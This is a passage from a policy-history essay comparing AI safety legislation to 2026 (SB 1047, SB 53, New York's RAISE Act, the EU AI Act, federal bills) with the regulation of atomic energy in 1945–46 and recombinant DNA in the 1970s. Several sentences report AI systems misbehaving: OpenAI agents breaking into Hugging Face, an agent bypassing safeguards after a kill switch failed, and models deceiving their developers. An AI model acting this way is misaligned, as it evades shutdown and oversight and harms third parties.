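President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had more force. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers to tell the government when they were training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and found more reasons to worry. The film may have increased his interest, but no clause in the order clearly comes from it or from a hearing.

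Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reports routine but had not finished it. The Biden administration had also called on Congress to develop its own policies, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Congress had passed nothing that would keep the duty in force.

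One part of the order did survive, its threshold of 10^26 operations. Legislators in California, New York and Utah, and later the sponsors of the main bill in the House of Representatives, all used it to decide which models to cover. Although the order was a soft rule, it gave people writing binding rules a definition they could copy.

Trump then turned to soft measures himself. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that his Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing before a model's release but included national security measures. In August 2026 the White House described a voluntary AI security framework to a handful of companies without publishing the details, which outsiders would need to tell whether a company is keeping its promises. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked to see how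 the government would review models before their wider release, and that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a public accord with Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Associated Press reports that it allowed for future regulation but relied largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The "Rogue AI" hearing took place the next day, too late to influence the text. Amodei and Altman had promised earlier that month to admit outside evaluators, so the accord probably added little to their commitments.

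### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Rishi Sunak's AI summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration committed them to cooperate on research but created no enforceable duties. Sunak's meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023 could have influenced his decision to hold the summit, but nobody has traced any of the declaration's wording to that meeting.

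The institutes have outlasted most of what governments announced that autumn. Britain turned a government taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and the United States set one up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. Their staff test frontier models and advise ministers and officials, which gives governments some of the expertise Congress lost when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American institute survived the cancellation of the executive order that had given it much of its work.

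The institutes' survival fits Downs's account, but they had no general power to demand access to a model before its release. They depended on agreements with the companies, which could limit that access if an evaluation became inconvenient.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would avoid them. California's legislators later made that promise a legal duty. In Britain, where ministers had promised binding rules in 2024, ControlAI's supporters were still asking for them in February 2026.

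### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. One of its official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that backs a bill and often helps write it. Orpheus, by contrast, had no draft bill to offer congressional staffers in 2023.

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to write into law what large AI companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The bill went well beyond those promises. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for the 2 April hearing, describes duties for developers and for companies that rent out computing power,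 and a new state body to oversee both. The early text also required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* lists six committee approvals between April and 15 August. During that period, Wiener narrowed the bill by limiting it to models that cost more than $100 million to train and exempting developers from having to shut down copies they no longer controlled.

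The largest changes came in the last of the six committees. Anthropic had written to Wiener in July offering its support if he amended the bill. On 15 August he dropped the perjury clause and the proposed regulatory division, though a smaller Board of Frontier Models remained. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they had done so. The attorney general could seek penalties only after harm or when a threat was imminent, and no longer for careless practices alone. Wiener said the amendments addressed core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry.

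A company's letter therefore shaped the bill. The changes became public at a meeting of the Appropriations Committee, which deals with expensive bills in a rapid session without testimony, so no witness there could have prompted them. It would be a mistake to count that meeting as a hearing that changed legislation.

Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Musk also gave cautious support and that Google, Meta and OpenAI remained opposed. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day.

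Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, published by the Office of the Governor of California (2024), he noted that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. One of his two main objections was that the bill would give the public a "false sense of security", quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. The other was that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks.

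Wiener complained that Newsom's message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In a statement from his office, he said voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Newsom's objections are consistent if the risk depends on how people use a model and not on its size. But rules on use, like those IBM had proposed to the Senate, would not cover a model that escapes during testing.

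### The expert report and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that leading researchers would help the state design better safeguards. Fortune (2024) points out that the best known of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill and ran an AI company that had raised $230 million. She led the group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. They published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and finished it in June.

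The group did not support or oppose any particular bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that governments collect reports of incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders check companies' claims. SB 53 had mainly covered whistleblowers and a public computing centre until July, when Wiener rewrote it and said he was putting the group's recommendations into it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the main requirements of the two bills.

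| Requirement | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Catastrophe | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
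| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish an edited copy | The same |
| Risk testing | Assess before use or release whether the model could cause a catastrophe | Publish a summary of assessments made under the company's own plan |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | No equivalent |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No equivalent |
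| Outside audit | Every year | No equivalent |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Computing providers | Must check on customers able to train a covered model | No equivalent |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection for employees who work on catastrophic risk |
| State oversight | Board of Frontier Models | No new board |
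| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

For the largest models, SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53 does. A first violation involving a model trained with $1 billion of computing power could have brought a $100 million penalty under SB 1047, based on the percentages in a summary by the law firm Pillsbury (2024). SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

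SB 1047 would have let the state judge whether a company's precautions were good enough. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its precautions and penalizes it for lying about them or failing to follow them. This makes the promises from Seoul enforceable, but a company can reduce what it must do by promising less.

SB 53's reporting duty also has a gap. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, although a separate clause covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so it is debatable whether the law required a report. SB 1047's broader definition included a model acting on its own in a way that showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

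Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't fully explain why he signed SB 53. Like the earlier bill, SB 53 covers only the largest models, regardless of how people use them, an approach he had said gave a false sense of security. But it imposes much lighter duties, and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom could also say that he was following experts he had chosen.

Of the American measures, SB 53 has the best-documented link between expert advice and legal text, because the report, the earlier draft and the amended bill are all public. The experts recommended outside checks, and Wiener's July version required audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final votes. In 2026 Newsom signed two more laws that partly restored outside checks. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by 2028, and AB 1405 sets up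 a register of AI auditors by 2029, LaCasse reports. Neither law includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

### New York and Illinois

New York went through much the same process in less time. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill forbade the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who in December agreed to sign the bill only after legislative leaders accepted a rewrite.

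The final law copies much of SB 53 and drops the earlier version's ban on risky releases. It is stricter than California's law in requiring incident reports within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Comparing the two versions shows what changed in the private negotiations, but not who asked for each change.

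Hochul wants to match California, which weakens the companies' complaint that they might face 50 different sets of rules. The complaint would be weaker still if other states used the same wording in their own frontier bills, such as Illinois's SB 315. But states that copy California also adopt its compromises, including its narrow definition of an incident, without having debated them.

### A bill already under way in Europe

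The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, with strict requirements for software that screened job applicants or controlled machinery, and had no rules for general-purpose models. National governments began to discuss such rules in late 2021. Their draft of December 2022, which came six days after ChatGPT's release, included some but left most of the details for later.

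ChatGPT's success exposed a gap in the European Union's draft AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on developers of the large models behind such products. That autumn France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect young companies such as France's Mistral. Under a compromise reached in December, all developers of general-purpose models would have to provide documentation. Those whose models posed "systemic risk" would also have to test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American executive order of October 2023.

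The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, have it withdrawn from the market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so they had hardly been tested.

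The Act's introductory text mentions models that copy themselves and the difficulty of keeping AI under human control. Under the definition used here, the early phase of concern therefore ended in the European Union in 2025, when those duties became binding, and in California in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. It continues in the United States as a whole.

Europe moved faster largely because it already had a bill. Members of the European Parliament could add a chapter to a text that governments had been negotiating for two years, while an American senator alarmed by ChatGPT had to start a new bill and find 60 votes. No single European hearing explains the result, but one expert, Yoshua Bengio, helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter in the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code sets out how developers can comply with the law.

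### Where federal bills stand in December 2026

The midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. By then, members had produced too many proposals to combine. These are the main proposals on frontier models.

| Proposal | Main requirements | Who could stop a model | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Published safety information, incident reports, outside audits | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Under revision in the House |
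| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban, a pause on advanced AI and approval before release | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | In committee in both chambers |
| Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Testing with government experts, perhaps a duty of care | Not settled | At a standstill in late September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut a system down | Homeland security secretary, after certain catastrophic incidents | Ted Lieu planned to push it in the new Congress |
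| Cantwell framework | Federal standards, continuous testing, audits before release | Not specified | Outline |
| Anthropic's draft | Regular checks by outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Anthropic was lobbying for it |

**Licensing and a ban.** The bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar goes furthest. Developers would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Altman suggested this kind of licensing in 2023 and called it disastrous in 2025, though he probably had a higher threshold in mind. The House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, The Standard reports. Nobody could train or modify one until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules, and people who recklessly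 broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Since nobody can test for that directly, it also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Inspectors can look for these, but existing models have already deceived people in experiments, so the clause, read literally, might ban products that millions of people use. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach.

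**Testing and audits.** The FRONTIER Act has a better chance because it has sponsors in both parties. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) notes that they drew it from their earlier and broader draft. They published that draft in June, before the attack, so the attack cannot have prompted the audits in it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a stronger power that has attracted less notice. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or its use inside the company, as well as its release, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

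In November Trahan began to rework the bill. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Daniel Kokotajlo had warned senators about this at the "Rogue AI" hearing seven weeks earlier, but Jacob Coxon had given the same warning in September, as had many others. The hearing could have influenced Trahan, who sits in the House, but the timing is the only evidence that it did.

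Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill that anonymous sources linked to Coxon's resignation. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) cites a Senate aide and a lobbyist who said the commerce secretary might get the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a requirement that resembles the duty of care in SB 1047. The sources had hoped for a bill by mid-September. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said.

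Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published her own framework a week later. Under it, NIST would write safety standards, and government testers and independent auditors would check models continuously, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. She also wants an emergency line to China, like the one between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. Cantwell chaired the committee until 2025 and could chair it again in January. If she does, her outline would be more important than many finished bills. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) reports that three other Democrats, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, have proposed a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department.

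Anthropic has also written a bill, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would need a judge's permission to block the release. The danger would have to involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, almost the same definition as in SB 53. Requiring a judge's permission would protect companies from a secretary acting on a whim or a grudge. But no other federal agency could order a developer to stop releasing a model, and a court case might take too long in an emergency.

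**Liability.** Crowell & Moring report that Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have a bill that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, and that Trahan has a similar one. Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat published another draft on 7 October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim damages from developers. Hawley had favoured a right to sue since 2023, so the witnesses of 2026 had little influence on his bill.

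Trump could also veto any of these proposals. If all members voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. A kill switch proposal might avoid a veto. Trump has said he favours a kill switch, the Hindustan Times reports, and the Republican John Kennedy has a bill for one in the Senate. It would also cost companies less than audits or a pause. But it might not work reliably. Tom's Hardware mentions an OpenAI agent that bypassed several safeguards after a kill switch failed, until staff stopped it by hand.

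Congress has acted more readily on data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up legislation on federal permits that includes protection for electricity customers. Voters can see its effect on their monthly electricity bills, and senators can support it without agreeing about superintelligence.

### The dispute over a select committee

Many Democrats wanted to set up a new committee before passing a new law. A select committee, which a chamber creates for a particular subject, could hold hearings on all of AI without waiting for Judiciary, Commerce or Homeland Security. Lieu and Bill Foster were promoting the idea before Coxon resigned. In mid-September, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*), but the Speaker controlled the timetable.

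Hakeem Jeffries will probably become Speaker in January and control it himself. In October he declined to rule out a select committee. By November some Democrats who expected to lead existing committees were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. A select committee would take away some of the power to hold AI hearings that these members would gain in January.

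Senators had the same argument. In a letter of 19 November to the two candidates for Democratic leader, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation", including outside evaluation of models (Hickenlooper, 2026). He also suggested a select committee and possibly a ban on recursive self-improvement. He had not yet said whom he would support, so the candidates had a reason to answer. Within three days Chris Van Hollen promised to pursue basic safety legislation in his first 100 days. He wanted compulsory independent evaluations, liability for risks from models that companies never release, and a joint committee of both chambers.

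Chuck Schumer's spokeswoman promised only an "ambitious AI agenda" drawn up with the incoming committee chairs. Ron Wyden, soon to be one of those chairs, wanted to see the specifics of a new committee, and Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees made no sense. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader on 1 December, so the person who had made the most definite promises could no longer keep them in that role. Schumer had not said whether he supported a select committee.

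House members who did not want to wait formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, with more than two dozen members from both parties. A caucus is an informal group that cannot issue subpoenas or approve bills. One of its three leaders is Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who asked about AI that automates AI research at the China committee's hearing in June 2025. He came to the hearing with that question, so he was evidently already interested in the subject.

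## Atomic energy and recombinant DNA: when scientists raised the alarm

In 1945 and again in the 1970s, scientists who had created a dangerous technology warned American politicians about it. Nuclear physicists began lobbying Congress in October 1945, and a law passed ten months later. In 1974 molecular biologists publicly called a halt to some of their own experiments, but Congress never passed a law on such experiments, and by 1977 many biologists were lobbying against one.

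### A warning that stayed secret

Physicists tried to limit what they published about uranium before any government asked them to. Early in 1939, weeks after German chemists had shown that neutrons split uranium atoms, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish results that could help Germany build a bomb. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* recounts that this attempt failed, partly because of poor communication with Frédéric Joliot's group in France. But by June 1940, a committee of American scientists was reviewing papers on uranium before journals printed them. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

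Five years later, some of these scientists were worried about what their own government would do. On 11 June 1945, seven members of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb, finished a report for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Nazi Germany, chaired the group, which included Szilard. The Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report, predicted that the bomb would stay an American secret for a few years at most, because scientists abroad already knew the basic facts, and that an arms race was certain without effective international control. The group wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city.

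Franck took the report to Washington and left it at Stimson's office. On 16 June four senior scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, told Stimson's committee on atomic policy that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima seven weeks later. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, so Franck's group was right about how long the secret would last.

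The report was classified, so the scientists who wrote it could not legally show it to a reporter or to most members of Congress. Officials who disagreed with it could set it aside without explaining why. The early phase of concern therefore began only in the autumn, when the scientists could talk to legislators.

### Two days of hearings

Lawyers working with Stimson's committee had meanwhile drafted a bill to control atomic energy in peacetime. On 3 October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass it, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that the bill alarmed the scientists because it gave a commission sole custody of all materials, plants and technical information. Military officers could serve as the commission's full-time administrator and deputy, who would hold much of the power.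 The scientists were also alarmed by the penalties for breaking its secrecy rules. The museum puts the maximum at five years in prison and a $100,000 fine, while Garisto (2021), in *December 1945*, puts it at ten years and $10,000.

May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had organised American science during the war. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they argued that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power and that the commission needed sweeping authority.

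Szilard, the physicist Edward Condon and the chemist Harold Urey protested that the hearing was too short. Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas of California said, "The American people must know more before their representatives act." TIME's *The Atomic Age* described scientists behaving as if they were "the world's guilty men" and flooding May's committee with complaints until it began to rework the bill.

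May gave way and added a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a young physicist from Chicago, testified that such strict rules would keep young scientists out of the field. The printed record of both days, the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic power. Atomic energy, hearings* (1945), is only 141 pages long. The committee still approved an amended version of the bill, but the delay gave the scientists time to organise, and the bill never reached a vote in the full House.

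### Physicists as lobbyists

Scientists disagreed about the bill. Oppenheimer supported it with some misgivings, and so did the famous physicists Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. The argument was especially fierce at Los Alamos, the laboratory Oppenheimer had directed, because of loyalty to him. On 16 October the physicist Willy Higinbotham wrote from there to colleagues in Chicago that there was "no unanimity of opinion here yet".

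By the end of the month, Garisto reports, scientists at the four main Manhattan Project sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington, where they would meet senators three times a week. The scientists also founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists, which began with a small office and one secretary. Their main demands were civilian control of atomic energy, less secrecy in research, and international control of the bomb. Their slogan, "No secret; no defense; world control!", meant that other countries could work out how to build the weapon, that nothing could stop it once an enemy had it, and that safety therefore depended on an agreement covering everyone.

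The scientists had advantages that few lobbyists have. They had made the bomb, which hardly anyone in Congress understood. The League of Women Voters, the Congress of Industrial Organizations (a union federation) and other large groups supported them. There was no atomic industry to oppose them, since the government owned nearly everything in the field. Their chief opponent was the Army, and many Americans didn't want soldiers running a new branch of science in peacetime.

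Some officials had their own doubts about the bill. John Snyder, who ran the office for converting to a peacetime economy, gave Truman a list of its faults, and Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. The scientists' campaign probably made Truman's decision much easier, but it is impossible to say whether Snyder's criticism would have been enough without it.

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, also helped the scientists. According to *Liminal 1946*, a historian's month-by-month account (Wellerstein, 2013), McMahon saw a chance to gain public attention by making atomic energy his issue. While the policy window was open, he persuaded the Senate to create a special committee and became its chairman. Condon, who had criticized May's hearing, became the committee's scientific adviser.

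McMahon's committee started hearings on 27 November, before he had introduced a bill. The record of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) covers sessions on five days in the first week. Senators spent much of the committee's time that autumn learning physics from scientists. Ban and colleagues found that committees call more researchers when they have no bill in front of them. McMahon's approach fits that finding well, but he was only one senator and was already sympathetic, so his case is weak evidence about committees in general.

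On 20 December McMahon introduced a bill that gave the scientists most of what they wanted in domestic policy. Five civilians would run the commission full time, and the government would encourage open research. Groves thought the bill's security provisions were weak and the military's role too small, and he objected to civilians having custody of the bombs.

### How a spy case changed the bill

In his draft, McMahon tried to distinguish basic scientific information, which would be free to share, from related technical information, which the commission could restrict. Quist reports that legislators found this distinction hard to make. For example, a measurement of how neutrons behave in plutonium is basic physics, but a bomb designer needs it too.

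In February 1946 the public learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had sought atomic secrets. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with documents the previous September. Wellerstein says Groves leaked the case to the press. Groves was not very worried about the spies, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought important. But the news badly damaged the campaign against secrecy.

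The affair had many features of a focusing event, such as sudden publicity and an easily understood threat. But the defection had happened five months earlier, and if Wellerstein is right, an official with a strong interest in the bill chose when the public would hear of it.

McMahon's committee rewrote the bill in April. It added a Military Liaison Committee, through which the War and Navy departments could object to the commission's decisions. It also added a category of information called Restricted Data, which covered nearly everything about making and using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and generating atomic power. Lawyers call such information "born classified" because it is secret from the moment somebody discovers it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

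The Senate approved the bill on 1 June. The House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy, hearings* (1946) then ran from 11 to 26 June, compared with the single day that Representative May had first allowed the previous October. The House added FBI investigations of anyone with access to Restricted Data and raised the maximum penalty for the worst offences to death or life imprisonment. Negotiators from the two chambers removed most of the House's amendments but kept these two. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

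| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs atomic energy | A commission with a powerful administrator, who could be an officer | Five full-time civilian commissioners | The same |
| Military role | Officers could hold the top two posts | Very small | A liaison committee that can appeal to the president through the service secretaries |
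| Secrecy | The commission decides what is secret | Basic science free, technical information restricted | Nearly all atomic information secret until declassified |
| Harshest penalty | Long prison terms | Lighter than in the final Act | Death or life imprisonment |

The scientists had attacked the May-Johnson bill over secrecy and defeated it, but they hardly fought the April changes. Answering a reader's question, Wellerstein explains that their movement had lost momentum by then and that they just wanted a law that did not put the military in charge. They gave up one of their three demands, less secrecy, to save another, civilian control. Wellerstein considers the Act much worse on secrecy than the May-Johnson bill, which would have treated atomic secrets like other military secrets.

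### Civilian control without international control

The scientists won civilian control. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium) and nearly every plant that could produce it in quantity. Private companies could run these plants only under contract, and anyone transferring more than a trivial amount of uranium ore needed a licence. Nine civilians would advise the commission on science. Congress wrote in the first section that it could not yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that any law would need revision. In 1954, it replaced the Act with one that opened atomic power to private companies.

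The commission's job included making bombs, and the American stockpile grew under civilian control, from about ten in 1946 to about 300 in 1950. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the military had custody of almost the whole stockpile from the Eisenhower administration onwards, although it still needed the president's authority to use the weapons.

The demand for international control failed. In March 1946 a group of American advisers, including Oppenheimer, proposed that a United Nations agency control the world's uranium and inspect the plants that used it. In June Bernard Baruch, Truman's representative, presented a revised version to the United Nations. His plan would have removed the Security Council veto on punishing violators, and the United States would have kept its bombs until it was sure the Soviet Union was not building any. The Soviet delegate,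 Andrei Gromyko, wanted the Americans to disarm first and each country to police itself. By September Baruch was telling Truman that no agreement was in sight. Meanwhile the United States had tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in front of the world's press.

Baruch's changes were probably not decisive, though Oppenheimer and others blamed them for the plan's failure. Stalin was already building a bomb in secret, and real inspections would have required him to open his country to foreigners. Wellerstein adds that later disputes over inspections and treaty violations made many of Baruch's changes look astute. The scientists' expertise had impressed American senators because the senators needed it, but Stalin had his own physicists.

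The Act set a binding rule in 1946 on who could handle atomic energy in the United States, but the early phase of concern about an arms race lasted longer. The Franck Report had warned mainly of that race, and no treaty placed binding limits on any part of it until 1963, when the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States agreed to stop testing weapons above ground.

### Biologists halt their own experiments

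Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms with enzymes and joining the pieces. They then put the result into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 can cause tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

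Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that the technique could be fairly easy, so many other laboratories would soon use it. In June 1973, scientists at the Gordon Conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The academy turned to Berg. In a letter published in *Science* in July 1974, his committee asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: those that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and those that used genes from animal viruses. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, as did James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure.

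Some of the signatories were giving up experiments that they could have been first to publish, which made the letter a more credible warning than most. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. But most scientists had to give up little, since it was temporary and covered only part of the field. Few laboratories could do the work, and most American ones depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research.

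About 140 people, nearly all scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. They argued for most of the meeting. On the last evening, several lawyers explained that a researcher whose bacteria made somebody ill could be sued, which participants later remembered as sobering. Berg and the other organisers then stayed up writing a statement, and a large majority accepted it the next morning.

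The statement's central idea was to match precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier experiments needed sealed rooms, filtered air and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The riskiest were to be postponed. This approach let most research restart without anyone claiming to know exactly how dangerous it was.

The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines, published on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which was little more than good laboratory practice, to P4, which resembled the facilities used for the deadliest viruses. They also ranked the weakened bacteria and prohibited six classes of experiment. A scientist who broke the guidelines could lose a government grant, and most university researchers could not do without one. But the guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their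 own research, and Boyer had co-founded such a company, Genentech, that April.

### The Cambridge hearings

Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory at P3, the second-highest containment level, in an old building in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Several of its own biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate. After a local newspaper reported the dispute, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, the same day the NIH released its guidelines.

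Vellucci had been quarrelling with Harvard for years. He told reporters that scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster, and he clearly enjoyed the attention. But he also ordered the experts to spell everything out, telling them, "We don't understand your alphabet." Mark Ptashne of Harvard and Maxine Singer of the NIH defended the research, while Hubbard and Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised it.

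After a second hearing on 7 July, the council asked for a three-month halt, later extended, to P3 and P4 work and set up a review board of Cambridge residents. None of the members worked on recombinant DNA, and they included a nurse, a doctor, a social worker, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. Over the next months they heard more than 75 hours of testimony, visited laboratories and held a debate in which each side could question the other.

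In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with extra precautions, such as requiring specially weakened bacteria in P3 experiments and having a city committee oversee the work. The council put these recommendations into an ordinance on 7 February. It was the first American law on recombinant DNA and, unlike the guidelines, it bound companies as well as universities.

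The hearings made the council act but did not settle what it should do. A few hours of argument between scientists had mainly shown councillors that experts disagreed. The board had six months, did not have to win votes, and could question the same person more than once. Its conclusions were close to the researchers' own position, which disappointed some critics, though the residents on the board also closed a gap the scientists had left. The law did not drive the industry away. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened laboratories in Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city became a world centre of the industry.

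### Why Congress passed no law

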